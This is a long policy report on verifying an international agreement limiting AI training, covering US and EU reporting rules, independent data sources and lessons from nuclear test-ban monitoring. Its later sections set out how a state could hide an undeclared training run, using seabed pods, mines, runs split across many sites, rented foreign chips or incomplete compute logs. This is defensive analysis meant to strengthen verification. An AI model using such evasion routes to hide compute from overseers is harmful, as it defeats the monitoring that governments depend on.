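The cluster threshold was high, equal to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed or 50,000 at their 8-bit speed. The owner of 30,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, would not have had to report the cluster. The government would have depended on the developer to report the run, with no cluster report to check the developer's report against.

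On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS has not announced any later round.

In September 2024 it proposed to make the reports regular. The draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) set out these steps:

1. Four times a year, a company emails BIS if it has carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or plans to in the next six months.
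2. BIS sends questions about the training, security and safety tests, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. The company has 14 days to complete a filing that BIS finds incomplete, and seven days to answer follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this for seven more quarters, after which it can stop.

BIS expected the draft to cover at most 15 companies, and noted that the 10^26 threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. The draft also dropped the condition that a cluster's machines sit in a single data centre, so it would have been harder to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. The draft covered the foreign branches of American companies, so some chips in places like Johor might have counted.

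This schedule left a wider gap than the EU's notice did for runs decided at short notice. A company that decided on a run in late April could have waited until mid-July to report it.

BIS never finalised the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office (China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*), and he did not need Congress, a court or the companies to agree. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so he could have continued the survey under his own order.

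The survey answers are of no use to a treaty partner. The law keeps them confidential unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. The draft rule did not include the number of companies that replied. Even if officials still have the files, the plans in them are nearly three years old.

### Voluntary access under a secret framework

In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave the government a way to examine unreleased models. The head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

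For verification, Trump's framework differs considerably from the plan Biden's officials worked out in 2023, although Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad They Won’t Show You* (2026) called them more or less the same. Biden's order covered planned training, used public thresholds and compelled companies to answer. Trump's framework provides for access to models before release, but developers can decline. A company that trained a model only for its own researchers could comply without telling anyone about it.

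Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government released 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they disclosed very little.

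The two sides reached an agreement that month about the remaining documents, but the administration then declined to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), citing the government's index, reports that officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. One of the records is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which officials withheld partly under an exemption for classified information.

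Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the framework is still operating. BIS published its draft rule, so a foreign government could see what the United States meant to collect and when the effort ended. But if the White House weakened or abandoned the current framework, outsiders might not find out for months.

The administration's September 2026 Accord with AI companies is more visible, but it is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, and on 3 December they agreed on dates for carrying it out, listed in a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its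 compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

None of these deadlines concerns training compute or chips. The signatories also do not include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, three of the five companies that Epoch AI estimates hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. Auditors could still become useful to a verifier, since they may see internal records that no satellite could capture. But a company could end its auditor's contract, and the next president could let the Accord lapse without revoking anything.

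### State laws and the next Congress

State reporting laws do not depend on who is president, but federal politicians have tried to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026.

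Congress could pass a law that overrides the state rules. The effect on verification would depend on what replaced them. California and New York require little information about compute, so a federal duty to report planned training runs, like the one BIS proposed, would help verification even if it replaced everything the states require. If Congress banned state rules without creating a federal reporting duty, the United States would have no mandatory reports tied to training compute.

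H.R. 9333, the incident-reporting bill, will lapse if it has not passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. A statutory reporting duty would be much more durable than Biden's order, because no later president could revoke it alone. But Trump could veto the bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

Congressional committees could act sooner on the secret framework. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not let the government withhold documents from Congress, though the White House could still fight a subpoena on other grounds.

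### Europe postponed its rules in public

The EU's duties are set by statute, and changing them has taken longer. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the EU adopted the changes in June 2026. Companies, campaigners and foreign governments had about seven months to read the drafts and object. The duty to report large training runs remained in place.

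The EU record is much better for a treaty than the American one. Ending the EU's reporting duties would take more than one election, because the Parliament and a large majority of the 27 member governments would have to agree. The Commission can still weaken the duties without new legislation, by raising the compute threshold or understaffing its 36-person enforcement unit.

Even after the postponed database of high-risk systems opens, it will have no earlier entries, so nobody will be able to compare one year with the next until at least 2028. If lawmakers postponed a source that a treaty relied on, verifiers would lack the baseline they need to notice a sudden change.

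### Who pays for the independent sources?

A president could not revoke Epoch AI's database of data centres, but its funders could stop paying for it. Epoch is a nonprofit whose main funder has been Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Epoch also does paid work for AI companies. OpenAI, for example, funded Epoch's FrontierMath test of mathematical ability. A government that disliked one of Epoch's estimates could cite these payments as a reason to doubt it, whether or not they had affected the result.

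Coefficient Giving has also supported work on MIT's incident tracker, so a change in its priorities could weaken two sources at once. The AI Incident Database is already short of money. The OECD, which runs the largest tracker, depends on dues from its members, and the United States pays the largest share.

If funding ran out, most of the old records would survive. Anyone can download Epoch's data, and the AI Incident Database publishes copies of its entries. But new measurements would stop, and the existing ones would soon be out of date. By Epoch's estimates, a database frozen in June 2025 would, 14 months later, have understated the compute running at Huawei's Horinger campus by a factor of four.

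Privately funded work has sometimes outlasted official support. China Focus describes a dialogue on AI between Brookings and Tsinghua University that began in October 2019 and has run for 12 rounds, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund it. By contrast, US-China climate cooperation, which relied on the two governments' leaders, shrank sharply when Trump withdrew support in his first term. But a dialogue is cheap to run, while a monitoring project has to keep buying images and paying analysts, and might have to do so for decades to support a treaty.

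Governments can also cut off independent researchers' access to satellite images. American satellite companies need federal licences, and the US government can restrict what they collect or sell on national security grounds. In March 2025 it temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been providing. If it cut off Epoch's access, the researchers would need a supplier outside the United States for the high-resolution images they use to count cooling fans.

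### Thirty years without a treaty in force

The test-ban network has survived larger political shocks than any of these AI sources has faced. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to *CRS report reviews U.S. nuclear weapons test moratorium* (Defence Industry Europe), a summary of a report by Congress's research service. Russia remained a signatory and said it would keep operating its monitoring stations. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) describes the alarm at the United Nations.

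The network could continue because the signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996 to build it without waiting for the treaty to take effect. They have paid for the network ever since.

The United States, the largest contributor, has not always paid on time. In 2007 it lost its vote in the organisation after falling $38 million behind, according to The Washington Times (2007). Its share was nearly a quarter of the roughly $100 million budget. Officials in Vienna warned that they might be unable to complete the network and that other countries might also withhold their dues. The network kept growing, but arrears remain a problem. By 26 July 2026, 94 states had paid that year's dues in full, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The United States had not, and China had paid only part.

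A commentary from the Hudson Institute objects that the Defense Department spends millions of dollars a year maintaining the network's stations in the United States, on top of the dues the US government sends to Vienna. It calls this double billing for a treaty the country has not ratified. The arrangement may be unfair to American taxpayers, but it means those stations can keep running even when the dues are late.

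In August 2026 the EU urged states to pay their arrears and expressed concern about the CTBTO's "zero nominal growth" budget, which does not rise with inflation (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026). At 3 percent inflation, such a budget would buy 14 percent less after five years. The EU also stressed keeping data availability high, since a network can lose data through slow repairs as well as through a political decision.

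A treaty in force would not guarantee funding either. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but in November 2026 the organisation that enforces it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation might have to pause work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

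### The stations that fell silent

On 8 August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa, a missile test site in northern Russia, killed at least five people. American officials believed it involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The test-ban network's seismic and infrasound stations recorded the blast.

Two days later, the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna. Stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo followed on 13 August. Their air samples could have revealed something about the device that exploded. The CTBTO said the operators had reported communication and network problems. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the accident was outside the CTBTO's remit and that countries send their data voluntarily. By 20 August, Bilibino and Zalesovo were transmitting again and had begun sending the missing data.

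Russia probably switched the stations off deliberately, given the timing, though nobody has proved it. If so, it was probably protecting a military secret unrelated to nuclear testing. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this kind of trouble when monitoring can expose more than whether a state is complying. Even an AI developer that had broken no rules would have a similar reason to disconnect a power meter or chip monitor that revealed how its training method worked.

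### What kept the data flowing

The treaty's legal status had less effect on routine monitoring than one might expect, since nearly all of the network was built and run without the treaty in force. It did matter when a country stopped cooperating, because Ryabkov could call the data voluntary on the grounds that the treaty had not taken effect. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) explains that on-site inspections also can't begin until the treaty takes effect, so the CTBTO can only practise them. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's interview with the CTBTO's head (2026).

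Shared funding gave partial protection. Other countries were due to pay more than three-quarters of the 2007 budget, so American arrears slowed the work without ending it. But a member that owes more than a fifth of the budget can still do serious damage by paying late.

Spreading the stations over many countries helped more. Russia could stop stations on its own territory from reporting, but it had no control over the stations in Norway that had also detected the explosion. Radionuclide evidence was harder to replace because the wind has to carry the particles to another station. AI monitoring data would be even harder to replace, because a power meter in one country cannot measure a data centre in another.

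Because all members receive the data, the other states could keep everything the four stations had sent before they went silent, and Russia could not take it back. The stations report regularly, so members could also see within days that data were missing. By contrast, only one government held the answers to the BIS survey, and outsiders would not have known if a company had failed to reply. An agency can also lose the data altogether, as the Energy Information Administration did when it agreed to destroy the electricity figures it had collected from cryptocurrency miners.

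An AI agreement could copy this arrangement by sending every declaration and meter reading to all the parties as soon as it arrived. A government could still leave, but the other parties would keep the data it had already sent and would quickly notice when new data stopped arriving. They would have to respond faster than in 2019, when the Dubna and Kirov stations sent no data for at least ten days. That is long enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP at one of the largest AI sites.

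## Would today's sources catch an undeclared training run in time?

Suppose two states agree to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP before it begins, and one of them secretly carries out such a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI rates one H100e at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. If the chips achieve 35 percent of that speed, the run takes

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 1.44 million seconds ≈ 17 days

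A run of 10^27 FLOP on the same chips would take about 167 days. Both runs would take twice as long with 16-bit numbers, which halve the chips' speed.

If the chips are H100s, their servers need roughly 120 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total closer to 150 megawatts, including the network switches. Nvidia's newer GB200s could supply the same computing capacity with about 83 megawatts.

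According to Epoch AI, the leading data centres each had about 100,000 H100e in mid-2024. Colossus 2 now has roughly 15 times as many, and a single building at Abilene has more than 100,000. A site with 100,000 H100e, which would have been among the most conspicuous in the world two years ago, is now fairly ordinary.

### Two years to build, 17 days to train

If the cheating state builds a new data centre for the run, outsiders have more than a year to notice cleared land, then roofs, cooling units and a substation, because a data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. But they have to look in the right place, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure for its researchers to hear about.

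Images can also be out of date. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) checked the addresses of large American data centres against aerial images and building maps, and warns that some new sites may not appear in either yet. Those were commercial sites in a country with public permits, so undeclared sites may be harder to find.

Chip purchases made before the run begins also leave traces in the seller's quarterly accounts and perhaps in customs records, but they are mixed in with everyone else's.

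| Source | Before the run | During the 17 days | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident trackers | nothing | nothing, unless the model harms someone | a listing, days or months after any harm that reaches the press |
| Reporting laws | an EU notice, if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe | the latest deadline for that notice, about day 16 | California's summary of risks from internal use, within about three months |
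| Registries | location and power of a European site, from an earlier yearly report | nothing | a Chinese filing number, two to eight months after the company applies; a European site's electricity use, 5 to 16 months later |
| Independent datasets | the building, its cooling and its approximate power; quarterly chip sales | turning fans and heat, as with any other work | a newer satellite image, weeks or months later; training details, if the developer publishes them |

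Almost all the useful information comes before the run. The EU's notice is the only mandatory report in the table that could fall due during the run. The run would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 40 hours, and the developer would then have at most two weeks to give notice. That deadline would fall about a day before the run passes 10^26 FLOP, but the notice would go to the European Commission, not to the other state.

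A longer run might not look any different. A 167-day run could have started and finished in the nine-month gap in Epoch's timeline for Horinger. Even with a new image every week, an analyst would have seen only fans turning, which is normal at any working data centre.

### An undeclared run in a lawful building

The state could use a known data centre instead of building a new one. One of Abilene's eight buildings, with about 127,000 H100e, could complete a 10^26 run in 13 days. The operator would stop serving customers on those chips, or pause some experiments, and start training. The run would need no new cooling units, permits or chip purchases.

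*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes this weakness in national technical means generally. Intelligence agencies can detect large AI sites and unusual patterns in energy use, hardware imports and payments, but are much less able to detect a violation that consists of running different software.

Detailed power readings might help, if a verifier could get them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is difficult to tell what work a chip is doing from its power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the observer. Temporary access to the operator's code would make this more feasible, because inspectors could record power readings for known jobs and compare later readings with them.

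The same work describes "compute accounting", in which the operator uses a checked log of what its chips did to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The log would have to be almost complete to reveal a secret run. A 10^26 FLOP training run needs about 40 million H100e-hours. The whole Abilene site, with 1.02 million H100e, can supply about 8.9 billion H100e-hours in a year, so the run would use 0.45 percent of its annual capacity. An operator could truthfully account for 99.5 percent of that capacity and still have enough left for the run. Checking shorter periods would help, since the same run would use about 5 percent of the site's capacity in a month.

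AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff and can question them and examine the hardware would make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide. That seems plausible for a declared site, particularly because a large run involves many people. But no existing agreement gives anyone this access, and none of today's sources supplies the logs.

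### Chips acquired against chips located

A verifier who cannot see the run might still notice that chips are missing by subtracting the number in known data centres from the number the country has acquired.

Comparing chip imports with installed chips has worked on a small scale, for one company and a few buildings, or has at least turned up a discrepancy worth investigating. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that the company's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

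Figures for a whole country are far less precise. Zakaria's estimate of the compute available to China, published by ChinaTalk, has a 90 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, which is as wide as thirty clusters of 100,000 H100e each. Even if Chinese companies had ten more such clusters than Zakaria's central estimate implies, the total would still be well inside the interval.

The interval should be narrower if the errors in the estimates for legal, domestic, smuggled and rented chips are independent. A rough calculation on that assumption gives about 2.2 to 4 million, and the difference between those two figures is still enough to cover eighteen clusters.

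Suppose the verifier wants a 95 percent chance of noticing a missing cluster of 100,000 H100e and will accept a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If errors are normally distributed, the estimated gap between acquired and located chips must have a standard error of about 30,000 H100e. Its 90 percent interval would then be 100,000 H100e wide, making the estimate about thirty times more precise than Zakaria's. That standard error has to include the errors in both the count of chips acquired and the count of chips located.

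Today's sources also locate far too few chips. The three large sites that Cottier and Bye found hold perhaps 240,000 of the roughly 3.6 million H100e inside China. The locations of the other roughly 3.4 million, enough for 34 clusters of 100,000 H100e each, are unknown. Most of these chips are presumably doing ordinary work in data centres, but these totals can't be used to identify which ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten did a similar subtraction for the whole world. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

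The limit is ten times the size of the cluster in this case, and it may be too low. A chip's owner can be known when its location is not, which may be true of Megaspeed's chips. Chinese companies have also bought chips through subsidiaries outside China, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) says it is unclear how many. A ledger of owners could list such chips correctly and still not show where they are.

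### Sources that repeat each other

Several published figures seem to support each other because they use the same evidence. Zakaria took his estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. For 2025, he used a Financial Times story about $1 billion of smuggled chips and the American case against Supermicro employees. Epoch AI also used both. If the prosecutors were wrong, Zakaria's 2025 estimate and Epoch AI's estimate would probably both have to come down.

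| Original evidence | Estimates that rely on it | How a cheating state might distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of buildings and cooling | Epoch's power estimates | disguise the building or its cooling |
| Chip makers' accounts | Epoch's figures on sales and owners; Zakaria's count of legal purchases | buy through front companies |
| Indictments and press investigations | smuggling estimates by Zakaria and Epoch | keep its suppliers from getting caught |
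| Trade and shipping records | estimates of where chips end up; C4ADS' list of diverted shipments | mislabel the goods |
| Online sales listings in China | part of CNAS' smuggling estimate | tell sellers to stop advertising |

A press report can look like a second source when it only repeats the first. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warnings about obscure sites and secret rental contracts almost exactly as they appear on Epoch's website. The article describes Epoch's work fairly but adds no separate observation of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of a million missing chips also comes from Epoch's data.

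The overlap causes the most trouble when it affects both the count of chips acquired and the count of chips located. Cottier and Bye's count of the chips at Horinger, for example, depends on Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales. If Epoch has overestimated sales of Huawei's faster chip, both counts are too high, and comparing them may not expose the mistake. A verifier could partly avoid the problem by comparing megawatts instead, because the power at known sites can be worked out from their cooling equipment without sales data. Converting the acquired chips into megawatts would still require knowing their types.

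Some smuggling evidence has a separate origin. Researchers at CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Taken at face value, the sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traders diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is around 450 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 H100e. The records are good evidence that the routes exist but are almost no help in estimating the total.

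Outsiders cannot tell how independent some commercial sources are. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the research company SemiAnalysis sells its own model of data centre activity, which also uses satellite images. Because the model is private, a government accused based on it could not check whether its data came from new observations or from the same announcements that Epoch had read.

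### How well could a secret data centre hide?

Few estimates of the chance of finding a hidden site have been published, and the most detailed one assumes a treaty far stronger than any under discussion. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in July 2026 published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI.

In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80 percent interval assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States also carries out the plan competently. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

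The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 100,000 would have been 0.5 percent of the total, well within that range. The comparison is loose because the scenario is set later. Commenters give a median of 1.5 million H100e for the secret project before allowing for detection. If that figure and the percentages describe the same effort, the forecasters have in mind a world with more than 100 million H100e.

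Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, says the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of the group's range. The governments would use the chip makers' customer records, control new production together and send auditors to each other's data centres. Public sources have far less access. Epoch's database covers an estimated 46 percent of world capacity, and a much smaller share of China's.

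The forecasters can tolerate some hidden chips because they estimate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Hidden chips are a bigger problem for a treaty on declaring training runs, because a secret project could use the same chips to violate it in 17 days.

Teague and colleagues examined one hiding place in detail, the seabed, for a cluster of exactly 100,000 H100e. They estimate that it would need 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 megawatts each, more than any independently verified underwater data centre has used per pod, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Power and cooling look feasible. Once the site was running, it would be hard to find:

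- At a depth of 35 metres, a current of more than about 0.17 metres a second would keep the warming at the surface below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation.
- Transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a floating microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the state's territorial waters. Ships' generators and wind farms make similar sounds.
- Neither ordinary nor radar satellites can see equipment that deep.

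Installing the pods would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables this site would need. Satellites can track the ships, and the few shipyards that could build the pods are well known.

A sealed pod on the seabed would also be hard to maintain. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians fix many such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which they could not do inside the pod. The operator would need many spare chips and connections, or frequent visits by ships.

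Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheat would more likely choose a mine, or a building that looks like a factory. Lorries could deliver the chips in ordinary shipments, and nobody would wonder why people came to work there. They think these sites may be harder to detect than underwater ones during construction, but easier afterwards.

Cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power, so high power use alone would not identify an undeclared training site. US officials have identified 137 mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The average is 75 megawatts, nearly enough to run GB200s equivalent to 100,000 H100s, and the largest mines reach 500 megawatts. Even if a utility reported every customer of that size, an investigator would still have to visit them to tell the mines from AI data centers.

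### Changing the case

The run could take other forms, some of which are harder to see from outside.

| Change | Chips | Length of run | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 H100s | 17 days | 120 to 150 MW |
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 17 days | 12 to 15 MW |
| Threshold of 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 17 days | 1.2 to 1.5 MW |
| Several sites | 5,000 H100s at each of 20 sites, at half the efficiency | 33 days | 6 to 7.5 MW |
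| Rented chips | 15,000 B200s | 44 days | about 30 MW |

If the threshold were lowered to 10,000 H100s, a site of that size would still be unusual enough to notice. It fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or a very large chiller plant. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s would not stand out, and there would be more candidates to check. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. The chip count would also be useless, because an interval 3 million chips wide could hide 3,000 clusters of this size.

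Developers can split a training run between data centres, though this makes it less efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that cheats would do this if a treaty banned large runs, and gives sites of 5,000 chips as an example. This is one of its reasons for recommending that chips be tracked through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret buildings. Each of the 20 sites in the table would fall below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

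The sites would have to exchange data constantly, and investigators could also look for that traffic. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes random inspections and inspections of suspicious sites. The operator could disguise the traffic or add misleading data, but evidence at one site might expose the whole network. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even when the clusters are small. All these methods depend on access that a treaty would have to create. Today's public sources do not record traffic between data centres, and 20 small sites would be harder to find using them than one large one.

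The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those B200s are equivalent to about 38,000 H100s, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in six weeks. This evidence counts against Zakaria's doubt that Chinese companies could use rented chips abroad for large-scale training.

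Carnegie notes that such rentals are lawful under current American rules, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. A company with such a contract could start an undeclared run without buying or renting anything new. An observer with a perfect picture of the building who also knew the chip type and the owner could still attribute the run to the wrong country.

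Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which 100,000 H100e would supply in less than two days. The developer would not have to declare the run, so there would be no breach to detect. Even if every source worked perfectly, the other state would not get the warning that the agreement was meant to provide. Lowering the threshold to keep up would mean looking for runs at smaller sites, closer to the 1,000-chip size that satellites cannot pick out.

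### Which breaches would come to light?

Today's sources are most likely to reveal a big new data centre that its owner does little to disguise. In the United States, outsiders would probably know about it well before the chips arrived. In China they might, since Cottier and Bye found three sites of about this size, but the large amount of unlocated compute suggests that outsiders could easily miss a fourth. Finding the building would show that the state had the means to do an undeclared run and would give the other party a reason to ask about it, but it would not show that a run had taken place.

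A developer might expose an undeclared training run by later releasing the model. Outsiders could test the model's abilities, and if the developer published its parameter and training token counts, they could estimate the training compute. This evidence would come after the breach, and the compute estimate would depend on the developer reporting those counts honestly. An employee could reveal much more at any stage, but the people who maintain public datasets can't count on that.

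Today's data would almost certainly not reveal an undeclared training run in a declared data centre, on rented chips or across many small sites, unless someone disclosed it. Intelligence agencies may do better, and a state considering cheating could not be sure how much better. That uncertainty probably deters cheating more than anything Epoch or a regulator publishes.

Short training runs matter because, in Coe and Vaynman's condition for a stable agreement, the chance of detection, τ, counts only until the secret effort succeeds. If a state can start and finish a run between two satellite images or two quarterly reports, τ has almost no effect. In their model, a state that cheats successfully still loses the benefits of the deal, because its new weapons become obvious. An AI model that stays inside its developer's network may never become obvious.

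Existing data would be much better for verifying a limit on building large data centres than for verifying a duty to declare training runs. Breaking a construction limit takes more than a year and requires a physical building, so a three-month-old satellite image could still reveal the violation in time.

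## Which existing sources are worth building on?

The seismic part of the test-ban network also began with data that governments were collecting for their own purposes. A group of scientists spent 20 years working out how to combine readings from existing national stations before there was a treaty to verify.

### How seismologists joined up existing stations

In 1958, British experts at a conference in Geneva proposed 160 to 170 purpose-built posts for detecting nuclear tests, but governments never built them. In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included American and Soviet scientists. Its task was more modest: to design a network from existing or planned seismic stations. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), written by an Italian member of the group, credits the idea of a standing group to two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and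 Hans Israelsson, who had concluded that occasional expert meetings would lead nowhere.

The group divided the data into two levels. For Level I, analysts at each station measured when a seismic wave arrived and how strong it was, and sent the numbers by telex over the network that weather services used. Level II was the full recording, which a station sent only on request for a particular event. The group then ran three worldwide trials.

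| Trial | What countries exchanged | Where experts analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Level I measurements | up to four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1991 | Level I measurements and full recordings | the same |
| 1995 to 2000 | continuous data from more than 200 facilities | one prototype centre in Arlington |

More than 50 countries took part in the third trial. The Arlington centre's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, about 53 a day, most of them earthquakes. The trials showed that rival governments' stations could report in a common format and analysts could turn the reports into a reliable daily list. According to North and Stead, the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna took over the work and the software on 20 February 2000.

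The trials did not show how the system would cope with a cheat. Countries took part voluntarily, and nobody tries to hide an earthquake.

Much also remained to be built. Ringdal (1996) described seismic monitoring as the most developed of the treaty's four technologies, largely because of the group's work. The other three networks, 151 stations in all, were less developed, and even the seismic stations needed better equipment.

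In 2000, the CTBTO certified its first station, a Norwegian array that the United States had paid for three decades earlier to record Soviet nuclear tests. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna recall in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the Pentagon's research agency shrank the array in 1976 after the agency's priorities changed. A source can therefore lose much of its funding and still become part of a treaty's monitoring system, if someone else keeps it running.

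AI researchers could run a similar trial on a small scale. Lawful data centres could take the place of earthquakes, because their owners have little reason to hide them. Teams in several countries could each estimate the power of the same ten sites and exchange one line of figures per site. Where they disagreed, they could request each other's images, then ask the operators for the true figures. This would give Epoch AI's method its first blind test. The comparison is limited mainly by distance, since a seismic station in Norway could record an explosion in the Soviet Union, but only satellites can monitor AI data centres from that far away.

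### The sources against the five requirements

| Source | Legal mandate | Coverage | Continuity | Timeliness | Cross-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data centres | No: nobody has to supply anything | Partly: the method works in China, but has found only three large sites there | No: one main funder, and images that the US can restrict | Partly: soon enough for a new building, too late for a training run | Yes for buildings and power; chip numbers rely partly on sales estimates |
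| EU compute notices | Yes: a deadline and fines | No: only models meant for the European market | Partly: only new legislation can end them, but the Commission can raise the threshold | No: up to two weeks after the threshold, and only to the Commission | No: confidential |
| California and New York laws | Partly: penalties, but no compute figure | No: only companies active in the state | No: the state or Congress could end them | No: every three months at best | Partly: public documents, but no figures to test |
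| OECD incident monitor and framework | No: voluntary | No: mainly English-language press, and mainly harm | Partly: many governments pay, but the US pays most | No: harm may come long after a breach, or never | Partly: public, but other trackers use the same stories |
| China's model filings | Yes, for public services | No: only China, and no internal models | No: one regulator controls them | No: months after training | Partly: outsiders can check the company, but not the compute |
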